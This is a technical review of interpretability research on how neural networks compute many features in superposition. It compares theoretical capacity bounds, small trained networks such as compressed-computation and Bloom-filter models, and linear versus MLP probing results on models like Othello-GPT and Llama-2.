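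Each of the F pairs on the list has a corresponding input in which exactly those two features are active. A network that answers wrongly on any fixed fraction of these inputs below one half still needs on the order of F log F bits. When the order of the outputs does not matter, Adler and Shavit prove a weaker bound of order F bits, provided that the error rate is small enough and the list contains no more than half of all possible pairs.

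The argument holds for any activation function and any way the network reads its features. It requires that the parameters can select any task from a large family, so it does not limit a network built for one particular function. Computing all F(F − 1)/2 ANDs is a single fixed task, so the parameters don't need to specify which ANDs to compute. This is why the random wiring can read them all out with fewer neurons than the bound would seem to allow.

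### Does the kind of readout explain the two scales?

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes the difference between d^(3/2) and nearly d² features to the decoding interface. In the Hänni design, features must remain approximately readable by inner products, and every linear readout of a crowded code has some cross-talk of at least about 1/√d. The correction layer can tolerate errors of this size only up to about d^(3/2) features. Adler and Shavit instead apply a threshold after each stage, which removes the cross-talk before it can accumulate, so on this view the two results do not conflict.

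Shi and colleagues argue that the exactness of the readout alone cannot explain the difference, because a cut-off at ½ makes any linear readout with errors below ½ exact. They point to other differences between the theorems. One network computes a fixed collection of all pairs, while the other must handle any list. Some guarantees cover every sparse input, while the theorem on deep circuits allows a negligible fraction of failures. The theorems also differ in how they count depth, precision and active features.

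Their logical point is right, and Adler and Shavit's code supports it. Inner products read the code's features with errors of about 1/log F, so for a fixed k and any fixed tolerance, the features are linearly accessible once F is large enough. A network can therefore keep its features linearly readable at every stage and still compute nearly d² of them. The Hänni design is also less linear than the contrast suggests, because its correction layer rounds neurons to whole numbers.

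The differences that Shi and colleagues list matter a great deal for the all-pairs theorem but explain less of the gap between d^(3/2) and d². The relevant Hänni theorem for that gap is about circuits, and it also allows an arbitrary list of gates at each layer. Both designs use a constant number of network layers per circuit layer. The difference in input coverage largely disappears when k is fixed, because there are then at most about F^k sparse inputs, and the chance that a randomly built network fails on any given one shrinks faster than any power of F. Some network must therefore work on all of them, as Hänni and colleagues note, assuming the rest of the proof can be completed.

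A more specific explanation is the number of neurons that each design gives to a feature. Suppose that a code writes each feature on A random neurons with random signs, and that few features are active. Each neuron then receives readings from FA/d features. The cross-talk between two features has a root-mean-square size of about 1/√d whatever A is, so the total noise on a neuron is about √(FA)/d. Keeping this small allows

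F ≲ d²/A.

With A = √d, this gives d^(3/2), and with A = log F, it gives nearly d². Both cases use the same kind of linear reading followed by the same kind of rounding.

Hänni and colleagues need as many as √d neurons per feature because their proof guarantees only that the readings passed between layers are within ε of the correct values. Their correction layer must therefore work even if every reading is that far off. If each feature had only A neurons, with A well below √d, most pairs of features would share no neuron, but a pair that shared one would have cross-talk of 1/A. Treating every reading as if it had an error of 1/A limits the design to about Ad features. The two limits, Ad and d²/A, meet at A = √d, which is the best choice under this guarantee and gives d^(3/2) features. Adler and Shavit avoid this limit because each stage of their construction starts from an exact code, in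 which most of the cross-talk is zero.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* correctly attributes the exponent 3/2 to the tolerance of the correction layer, but the exponent comes from requiring a small error on *every* reading, not from linear readout in general. Hänni and colleagues informally estimate that a network can probably store and compute with around d² features, so they do not treat d^(3/2) as an upper limit either.

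At realistic widths, the exponents may not matter much. Suppose that each feature has √d neurons in the Hänni design and log₂F in Adler and Shavit's, and that noise of ¼ on a neuron is acceptable. With d = 4,096 and one active feature, the noise formulas allow about 16,000 features in the Hänni design and about 20,000 in Adler and Shavit's. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed constants, but the logarithms can cancel most of the advantage of the larger exponent.

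### What each design would look like in a trained network

If a trained network used one of these designs, its weights and activations should show it. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, the designs predict roughly the following, with unknown constants set to one:

| | Hänni and colleagues | Adler and Shavit |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per feature | About √d, or 64 | About log d, or 12 |
| Cross-talk between two features | About 1/64 for many pairs | Zero for about 97% of pairs, usually 1/12 for the rest |
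| Wiring of an AND | Neurons combine many random pairs, and the readout selects the relevant ones | Both inputs have positive weights onto the same small set of neurons |

The distribution of cross-talk would be more informative than its average, because the mean-square value is about 1/d in both designs. The number of neurons per feature would also help, especially if researchers measured how it grows with width.

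A network that uses either design should erase small disturbances to its activations and respond abruptly to larger ones. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence of such plateaus in GPT-2 Small, but the plateaus would not show which design a network uses. A successful probe for an AND would not show this either, because ANDs can be read even from random layers.

Neither paper proves that training produces the design it describes. Their theorems cover Boolean features, sparse inputs and weights that the researchers chose, whereas real features may be continuous or active much of the time. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent, and other small networks have learned sparse binary codes. Counting neurons is a poor way to distinguish the designs in such small networks, because at d = 50, √d is about 7 and log₂d is about 6.

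## What small trained networks learn: the compressed-computation experiments

The designs in the previous section use hand-chosen weights. To see whether training produces anything similar, researchers have studied a network with 50 ReLU neurons trained to compute 100 simple functions. Three papers co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim reached different conclusions about it. The first took the network's low error as a sign that it computes more functions than it has neurons. The second traced the low error to a flaw in the task. The third removed the flaw, changed the training objective and obtained a network that does share its neurons among all 100 functions.

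### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components. Each of its F = 100 features is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix E writes each feature along its own unit direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The 50 neurons read from this space and add their outputs back into it, and Eᵀ then reads off 100 results. The target for result i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A *residual connection* carries the input past the neurons unchanged, so it seems the neurons only have to supply ReLU(xᵢ).

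The simplest solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature causes no error when it is negative and a squared error of xᵢ² when it is positive, so its average error over the range from −1 to 1 is 1/6. With half the features ignored, the average across all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features about equally.

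Braun and colleagues therefore described the network as performing more computations than it has neurons. They called this *compressed computation* instead of computation in superposition because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should. Their method found a component for each of the 100 functions. But the method is designed to reproduce the network's outputs, so finding these components does not show how well the network computed the functions.

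### The linear term in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons had a different task from the intended one. The network's output is

Eᵀ(Ex + V ReLU(UEx)) = EᵀEx + W_out ReLU(W_in x),

where U and V are the trained weights, W_in = UE and W_out = EᵀV. The first term comes from the residual connection. It would equal x if the feature directions were perpendicular, but random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Write M = I − EᵀE for the difference (this M is unrelated to the readout matrix RW in earlier sections). The residual connection then supplies x − Mx, and the neurons have to make up the rest of the target:

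(x + ReLU(x)) − (x − Mx) = ReLU(x) + Mx.

The term Mx mixes a little of every other feature into each result. The low loss turned out to come from this mixing, even though it seems to give the neurons more to compute.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them vary M. The M from the random embedding reproduced the original results, and a random symmetric matrix matched them almost exactly. With M = 0, the network's loss did not fall below 0.0833 on sparse inputs. They also trained networks with random matrices as M, whose entries had a standard deviation σ between 0 and 0.08. The loss fell as σ rose to about 0.03, then increased.

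Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing only helps training find a good solution that would then work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on the clean target. Its loss immediately went back to the naive level.

### Why the mixing makes the task easier

The paper does not explain quantitatively why mixing lowers the loss, but a rough calculation accounts for most of the effect. Take inputs with exactly one active feature, which gave Bhagat and colleagues much the same results as their other sparse inputs. The simplified network has no biases, so when feature j has a positive value v, the output is v times column j of the fixed matrix

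C = W_out ReLU(W_in).

The matrix C has rank at most 50, because there are only 50 neurons. Without mixing, C would equal the 100 × 100 identity matrix. The lower bound from the section on linear readouts applies here, so the squared entries of C − I add up to at least F − d = 50. Averaged over features and values, this gives a loss of at least 0.0833. On these inputs, then, no network of this form can have a lower loss than the naive solution, however it shares its neurons.

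With mixing, C should equal I + M for positive inputs. A matrix of rank 50 can match I + M along 50 directions but misses the other 50. If M = 0, each missed direction adds a squared error of 1. If M has an eigenvalue of −0.4 along some direction, the eigenvalue of I + M there is 0.6, and missing that direction adds only 0.36. About half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix are negative, so the network can match the roughly 50 directions where M's eigenvalues are positive and miss those where they are negative.

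The mixing also adds error, because the target for a negative input is still Mx. If the neurons simply stay silent on negative inputs, the total for a random symmetric M is approximately

loss ≈ (0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²) / 6.

This falls from 0.083 at σ = 0 to a minimum of 0.063 at σ = 0.028, close to the σ with the lowest measured loss. The trained weights also fit the explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' reading and writing directions lie mostly in the span of M's top 50 eigenvectors, and that the product W_out W_in preserves those directions while strongly weakening the others. The weights into the neurons are mostly non-negative, which keeps the neurons from activating when the only active feature is negative.

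The formula also suggests why M was so favourable. Braun and colleagues chose a 1,000-dimensional embedding because the trained network beat the naive baseline at that width, whereas narrower embeddings caused more interference. According to the formula, the advantage disappears when σ reaches about 0.057, which corresponds to about 310 dimensions. They therefore selected an M of a helpful size when they chose the width based on the network's loss.

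How the network arranges its individual weights is less clear. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand by factorising M into two matrices, one of them non-negative. Its loss was lower than the naive loss over a range of σ but higher than the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse. Shi and colleagues point out that the sweep over σ shows single training runs without error bars. These limitations matter little for the drop to the naive loss at M = 0, because the rank argument predicts it for the sparsest inputs.

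Bhagat and colleagues also found a likely reason for the earlier doubts about sparsity. When features are active more than about 20% of the time, training finds a different solution, in which the network gives half the features a neuron each and approximates the others with a roughly constant offset. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so their curve combined results from both solutions.

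### Training on the fourth power of the error

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x). They also dropped the embedding from their main experiments after finding that it made no difference to the solution. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so an input had two active features on average.

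This network still computed only half of the 100 functions when trained on squared error. Replacing the squared error with the mean fourth power of the error led the network to learn all 100 about equally well.

They measured the change by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by the mean error. This ratio is 1 if half the features are perfect and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error and 0.031 with fourth-power error. The other exponents they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also gave ratios below 0.05, and the results barely varied across ten random starts.

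Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the fourth power because it penalises large errors more heavily, which should favour a network that approximates every feature over one that ignores half of them. The rank argument makes this more precise. Suppose one feature is active at value 1, and the network shares its neurons evenly so that each feature has half a dimension to itself. If the network outputs g for the active feature, the squared cross-talk on the other 99 outputs adds up to at least g². Spread evenly, the total errors are

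squared: (1 − g)² + g²  fourth power: (1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99.

| Solution | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Half the features exact, half ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neurons shared, g = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Neurons shared, g = 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.0056 |

The best shared solution has the same squared error as the naive one. When several features are active, shared neurons cause further interference, which probably explains why training on squared error settles on the naive solution. If the loss is instead the fourth power of the error, a hundred small errors add up to far less than one large error, so the shared solution has a much lower loss. Any exponent above 2 also favors sharing, which fits the experiments.

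The fourth-power error is lowest at g = 0.82. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim activated one feature at a time, their network's output rose with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1. They explain this as a compromise, because a weaker response to the active feature also leaks less into the outputs of the many inactive ones. Their network beat the naive solution by a factor of 28, less than in the table, but real cross-talk is not perfectly even and most of their inputs had more than one active feature.

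The last row of the table also limits the sense in which the network "computes 100 functions". On inputs with one active feature, the shared solution has a higher total squared error than a solution that ignores half the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim show that every feature's squared error is far below the baseline of ignoring it, but they measure this only on inputs where that feature is positive. Their measurement therefore leaves out cross-talk onto absent features, which the fourth-power loss does include. The network has learned to avoid large errors but makes many small ones, which would be reasonable if later layers could remove them, but this network has no later layers.

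### A short codeword for each feature

The new network's weights are regular enough to describe almost completely. The weights from features to neurons fall into two separate groups, around 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has large weights onto 5 to 7 neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its *codeword*, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. Two codewords share about half a neuron on average.

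A positive feature activates the neurons in its codeword, and its slightly negative weights elsewhere help keep the other neurons off. A negative feature pushes its codeword neurons below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The output weights read each feature from the neurons that encode it. As a whole, the output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, and replacing them with that pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

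To check that the network identifies a feature by *which* neurons are on, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produces and placed them on the neurons in another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output was the second feature's. The test involves one feature at a time and measures only which output is largest, so it supports the account of how the network identifies features but doesn't show how accurately the network computes their values.

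They then rebuilt the network from the list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one weight for neurons outside it, and one scale for a pseudoinverse readout. In the table, the trained network's loss is 1.

| Network | Fourth-power loss |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, every input weight fitted separately | 1.05 |
| Designed codewords, evenly spread and with small overlaps | 1.12 |
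| Random codewords with small overlaps | 1.36 |
| Random codewords | 1.90 |
| Half the features exact, a constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

Each designed codeword has five neurons. A program reduced the overlaps by repeatedly swapping neurons between codewords and keeping each swap that did not increase the sum of squared overlaps. The resulting codewords perform as well as the trained ones, so which neurons they use matters little as long as the overlaps are small and even.

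The differences between the three-number version and the trained network are harder to interpret. Neurons that serve more features have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation among the large weights. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted weights to a designed code in which every neuron serves the same number of features, the weights varied almost as much. The trained output weights also differ slightly from a pseudoinverse. This difference matters little, since a network trained from the start with a pseudoinverse readout came within 5% of the original loss.

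Errors were also spread over all features in a larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, though less evenly when the embedding had only 50 dimensions. In these cases the researchers checked only how the errors were distributed and did not look for codewords.

The codewords resemble the sparse random codes in the previous section's constructions, although the task here involves continuous values and a single layer. Training does not always produce sparse codes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs, and the network spread each computation across many neurons.

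### What kind of decoder the network uses

Whether the readout is linear depends on whether the features are read before or after the ReLU. After the ReLU, each output is one inner product with the 50 neuron activations, so *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* classes this network as having a linear readout. Before the ReLU, each neuron holds a weighted sum of all 100 features, and the outputs are a nonlinear function of those sums.

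Suppose two features have codewords of five neurons each, with one neuron in common. The large weights are 1, the small ones are 0, and the readout averages the neurons in each codeword.

| True values | Correct outputs | Readout after the ReLU | Same readout before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.2 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, −0.8 |
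| 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.2, −1 |

The ReLU removes the negative feature's own reading in the last two rows, as the task requires. In the last row, it also removes the negative feature's cross-talk, but only because no positive feature is active. In the third row, the two features cancel on the shared neuron before the ReLU acts, which lowers the reading of feature 1. Cross-talk from positive features passes through the ReLU to the output.

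Here the nonlinearity acts on shared neurons first, and the linear step comes last. The threshold or ReLU readout described earlier in the report instead applies the nonlinearity to each feature's reading after the inner product. The network also produces every output in one fixed pass, so it does not search for the sparsest explanation of its activations.

The order of the two steps also helps to explain why squared error leads to superposition in some toy networks and not in others. The autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues learned superposition with squared error. Their bias and ReLU come after the readout, so they can remove cross-talk before the loss is computed. In the compressed-computation network, nothing follows the readout, so all the cross-talk adds to the loss. *If you're training any type of toy model of superposition* (2026) argues that squared error is an unusually bad choice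 for any such network, though it notes that the effective loss in Elhage and colleagues' autoencoders was not plain squared error. Shi and colleagues caution against concluding that storing features and computing with them always need different training objectives.

### A network that reports only which features are present

A network that only has to detect features can use a cruder code. Gibson (2026, *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*) trained a network with one layer of ReLU neurons on sets of tokens, the units of text that language models process. Each input represents a set of a few tokens as the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by a random positive strength. The network has to give equal probability to every token in the set and none to the rest of a much larger vocabulary, so it must ignore the strengths.

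The trained input weights again fall into two groups, so each token has a small, apparently random set of neurons. Gibson compares the result to a *Bloom filter*, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter gives each item a few positions in a row of bits and switches on the positions of every item in the set. It reports an item as present if all of its positions are on. It never misses an item in the set, but it wrongly reports an absent item as present when items in the set happen to cover all of its positions.

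Gibson first worked out how a ReLU network could do this exactly. Suppose token A has positions 1, 4 and 7 and strength 0.6, while token B has positions 4, 5 and 9 and strength 1.4. The sums at positions 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 are then 0.6, 2.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 1.4. A residual connection carries these sums forward, and the neurons subtract whatever exceeds a fixed cap, say 0.5. All five positions now hold 0.5, so their values no longer reflect the tokens' strengths.

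A linear readout then adds up the values at each token's positions. Tokens A and B both score 1.5, the maximum, while a token with positions 1, 5 and 8 scores 1.0. The final step, a *softmax*, turns scores into probabilities and can separate 1.5 from 1.0 as sharply as a cut-off would. But an absent token with positions 1, 5 and 9 also scores 1.5, so the network wrongly reports it as present.

The trained network behaved much like this. On most random sets it gave nearly equal probability to the correct tokens, and the rare failures formed a separate group. In one failure Gibson examined, the network output an extra token whose positions were all covered by the others. Tokens with a single uncovered position received a smaller but noticeable probability. The large positive input weights and the negative output weights were in exactly the same positions, as expected if the neurons subtract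 the excess. In the inputs Gibson inspected, activations that varied widely before the neurons fell into a narrow range afterwards.

The explanation is incomplete. The large weights vary in size, and the scores Gibson calculated from them vary more than the network's actual outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that almost the same puzzles remain for their own network. Gibson does not claim that language models use Bloom filters.

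When active tokens share positions in this code, fewer positions are on in total, so an absent token is less likely to be covered. Overlap can therefore help a network that only detects which tokens are present. In the compressed-computation network, which has to compute values, the same kind of overlap distorts the values of both features.

Cross-talk gives the compressed-computation network small errors on almost every input, while an ideal Bloom filter is exactly right on most inputs and badly wrong on a few. The width a Bloom filter needs grows only with the logarithm of one over the failure rate, so reducing failures further takes little extra width.

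### Recognising names with and without superposition

A trained network may not use an efficient design that works on paper. A small experiment on memorising names compared such a design with what a trained network learns. The network receives one first name and one last name and must decide whether they belong to the same person among eight famous athletes. No single threshold on a weighted sum of the names can do this. "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" together contain the same names as "Babe Manning" and "Peyton Ruth", so the two correct pairs cannot both score above the threshold while the two wrong pairs score below it.

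The researchers first designed a solution that uses superposition, with six neurons that each have a bias of −1 and respond to the first and last names of four athletes. Each athlete has a different set of three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates all three of Manning's neurons, whereas "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two that Manning and Ruth share. A cut-off at 2.5 separates correct pairs from wrong ones. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of names, so 64 athletes would need only 12.

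In a six-neuron network trained on the same task, a couple of neurons used this method, adding up evidence for correct pairs of names. Other neurons worked two at a time and used a simpler method, giving each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, such as +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning". The scores of a correct pair canceled, while those of a wrong pair left a positive or negative remainder. One neuron detected positive remainders and the other detected negative ones, and activity in either counted as evidence against the pair.

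Two such neurons can handle any number of athletes, as long as no name appears twice and the scores are precise enough to tell apart. The researchers confirmed that a two-neuron network can learn this, using a variant of the ReLU that lets some negative signal through. Random changes of about 10% to its weights reduced its accuracy, but further training restored it.

The cancelling method gives the right answer without representing which athlete the names belong to, because every correct pair produces zero. A later layer could not use that output to look up the athlete's sport. The design with three neurons per athlete preserves the identity, and might be more useful in a network that has to use it in a later step. The trained network had no such step, so individual athletes did not have to be readable from its code.

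## Diagnostics that train a probe

Researchers usually test whether a feature is linearly accessible by training a linear probe and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe on the same activation vectors and comparing their scores on held-out inputs. The MLP is a small network with one or two hidden layers of ReLU neurons. Under the usual interpretation, given in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), a high linear score suggests that the network encodes the feature linearly, while a significantly higher MLP score indicates a nonlinear representation.

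Both inferences are weaker than they look because the scores also depend on how researchers define the label, how many examples they have, and how well the training works.

### What each outcome can mean

A ReLU MLP with at least two hidden neurons per output can copy any linear probe, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The best such MLP is therefore never worse than the best linear probe, so if a trained MLP scores lower, the cause must be the training or the data. If it scores the same or higher, the result is ambiguous.

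| Result | Possible cause in the activations | Possible cause in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Both probes score well | One direction reads the feature | The probes read something correlated with the feature, or build it from simpler features |
| The MLP scores much higher | No single direction reads the feature | The MLP computes or memorises the label, or the linear probe is badly fitted |
| The linear probe scores higher | None | The MLP overfits or trains badly |
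| Both fail | The layer lacks the information | Too few examples, or the feature needs a decoder that neither probe learned |

Most of these tests use logistic regression, which amounts to a threshold readout, so a tie with an MLP doesn't show whether a feature needs a threshold or can be recovered by a plain linear readout. For the two sparse features stored in opposite directions on a line, a cut-off detects each feature on nearly every input, but no linear estimate of its value gets an R² above ½. On that code, the linear probe would tie with the MLP on classification but do much worse on regression.

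The training inputs also matter, because both probes may learn a rule that fails on combinations of features that were not in those inputs. Linear probes failed this way in synthetic experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

The best-known gap in error between linear and MLP probes comes from Othello-GPT, the eight-layer transformer (d = 512) mentioned in the first section. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. For the network trained on random legal games, the error of the linear probes never fell below 20%, while an MLP reached 1.7%.

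Li and colleagues also tried the linear and MLP probes on a network with random weights. The MLP's error was 25–26%, hardly better than the linear probe's 27–29%, so the MLP was not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. They concluded that if the trained network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, above the 98.7% that the MLP probe reached with black and white labels.

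A little algebra shows why the label made such a difference. Let m be +1 if a piece belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A piece is black exactly when m and t have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, neither m nor t on its own carries any information about the colour, and no weighted sum of them separates black from white. An MLP needs only two hidden neurons:

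ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t),

which is 2 for a black piece and 0 for a white one.

The linear scores on black and white fit this account. Always guessing "empty" is right for about 53% of squares. A probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of the others would be right about 76% of the time, and the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues levelled off at 75%. (Those of Li and colleagues did slightly better, at just under 80%.)

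The gap was real but specific to the colour labels. Across both players' turns, a disc's colour is not linearly accessible in Othello-GPT, but whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" is. Nanda and colleagues see their result as adding to the earlier one, not contradicting it. They also found that pushing activations along the new directions changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the more elaborate edits of Li and colleagues. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the "mine" and "yours" probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT, and later work such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) starts from the linear board representation.

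The baseline with random weights could not have revealed the problem, because the trained network did represent the two variables that the MLP multiplied. There is also no general method for finding the better label. In Othello the rules suggest it, since whether a move is legal depends on which pieces are the player's own, but most properties of text have no such rules.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

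Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the comparison on continuous values, which makes it a test of value recovery. They fed names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines to Llama-2 models and trained probes to predict coordinates or dates. Their MLP had 256 hidden neurons. These are the R² scores on held-out names for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

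| Dataset | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Across three model sizes and six datasets, the MLP never gained more than 0.020 and scored lower in half of the 18 cases. Its worst result was on headlines in the smallest model, where R² fell from 0.564 to 0.467. By the argument above, that drop must come from training.

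Gurnee and Tegmark took the small differences as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least make them linearly decodable. The second claim is safer because, as they point out, a model might only have a feature for each country. A linear probe could then add up the country features, each weighted by the country's latitude, and place every city at the centre of its country, with the latitudes coming from the probe's weights.

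Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the locations of places, leaving out one country at a time. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted positions lie closer to its true location than its own predicted position does, so random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model learned coordinates, since a hierarchy of regional features could also produce it.

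### Comparisons on newer models

Comparisons from 2026 also mostly find small gaps. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probed four language models for the truth of medical statements written in four styles. *MedProb* (2026) used three sets of medical questions to probe models that process images and text. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

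| Task | Model | Measure | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of medical statements | Average of four | AUROC | 0.741 | 0.763 |
| Medical image questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Medical image questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | Macro-F1 | 82.3% | 71.3% |
| Medical image questions | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Accuracy | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Medical image questions | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Macro-F1 | 85.9% | 81.1% |

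The MLP's gain on medical truth exceeded the statistical uncertainty in only one of 16 combinations of model and style. Whether the two probes tie can also depend on the metric. On the image questions, they tied on accuracy, but the MLP scored 11 points lower on macro-F1 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The amount of training data may determine whether a linear or an MLP probe scores higher. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed language models for mathematical misconceptions with 565 examples, and the MLP scored below the linear probe in 11 of 12 cases. On a second dataset of 15,384 examples about mathematical concepts, the MLP scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in macro-F1. The tasks also differ, so this doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, but overfitting on the small dataset would produce this kind of reversal.

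An MLP probe can also outperform a linear probe by computing something that the network has not computed. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, in the part of the image model CLIP that processes captions. In the early layers, the MLP found more than the linear probe, with a peak score of 0.214. But the same MLP scored 0.218 on a plain list of the words in each caption, so it didn't need anything CLIP had computed. By the tenth layer, the MLP's advantage over the linear probe had disappeared.

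These results make it unlikely that most of the properties researchers ask about in language models need a complicated decoder. They are much weaker evidence about features in general, because researchers choose properties they can name and label, which tend to be common. In the text networks of Prieto and colleagues, a linear decoder recovered the few hundred most frequent words, but about four thousand rarer words needed a ReLU, and a survey of common properties would have missed them.

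### A matched comparison in small networks

In a language model, nobody knows how well a linear probe could have done with perfect training. In a small network, researchers can check the probe against the network's own output layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* does this with the compressed-computation networks, which have d neurons and F = 2d features. The researchers switched on k features at a time and used two decoders to identify the active ones. One decoder applied a cut-off to the network's own output, and the other was a linear probe with a constant and a cut-off, trained on the activations of the same neurons.

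The first version of the comparison favoured the probe because it compared a network with a fixed cut-off of ½ to the best of 18 kinds of probe, most of which had tuned cut-offs or took their input before the ReLU. In the matched version, both decoders take the activations after the ReLU as input, and each has one cut-off chosen on validation data. The score is the largest k at which a decoder gets all F features right on at least 95% of test inputs.

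The team predicted a tie and registered that prediction in advance. The decoders tied in 103 of 120 trained networks with d = 50, 100 or 200. But 60 of those ties were in networks trained on squared error, where neither decoder met the standard even with a single active feature. This would be expected if such networks ignore about half their features, as the earlier experiments on compressed computation found. Of the 60 networks trained on the fourth power of the error, 43 tied with the probe, 15 did better and 2 did worse. In a separate run at d = 400, with ten networks of each kind, the network had a larger lead. The table shows the average lead in active features, with negative numbers where the probe did better.

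| Training | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 200 | d = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-power error | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | −1.00 | −2.00 | −2.30 | −2.60 |

In every case, some linear probe performs as well as the trained network. As the previous section explained, these networks have a linear readout after the ReLU, and the probe may be any linear map of the same activations, so its training could have found the output layer itself. The first row is therefore not a sign that the networks use a nonlinear decoder that a linear probe can't match.

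The researchers confirmed that probe training had missed a better readout by scoring each network's output layer with the validation measure they had used to pick the probe. The output layer beat the chosen probe in all 80 networks trained on the fourth power of the error with d of at least 100, including a second batch with more features or denser training inputs. The margin was largest at d = 400, where the network's lead was also largest.

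In all 90 untrained networks, the chosen probe beat the network's own output layer, so this measure does not always favor the output layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* concludes that the sign of the difference reflects how the code came about. However, the control is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the untrained output layers were easy to beat. Each is the pseudoinverse of the network's code, which is the best linear readout before the ReLU, but the network applies it after the ReLU.

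It is not yet known why the training missed the better map. The search may have been too coarse, or the probes may have been trained on the wrong loss, since they minimised standard losses such as the logistic loss, while the score counts inputs with every feature right. Starting the training from the output layer would distinguish the two explanations. The search was the problem if the probe stays there, and the loss was the problem if it moves away and gets worse. The researchers have written the code for this test but report no result.

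They also withdrew several of their earlier claims. The project began with the claim that a trained network's thresholded output keeps working where linear readouts of its code fail, but the matched comparison does not support it. The second claim was that a probe placed before the ReLU beats the network by a full active feature, and they had taken this gap as a measure of the information the ReLU destroys. The third was that two ways of scoring the decoders disagreed. The second and third claims came from a bug in the search for the best cut-off, which never tried the default of ½ and so lowered the network's score by up to five active features at d = 400. With the bug fixed, the two scoring methods agree, and the advantage of probing before the ReLU shrinks to a quarter of a feature or less in trained networks and reverses at d = 400.

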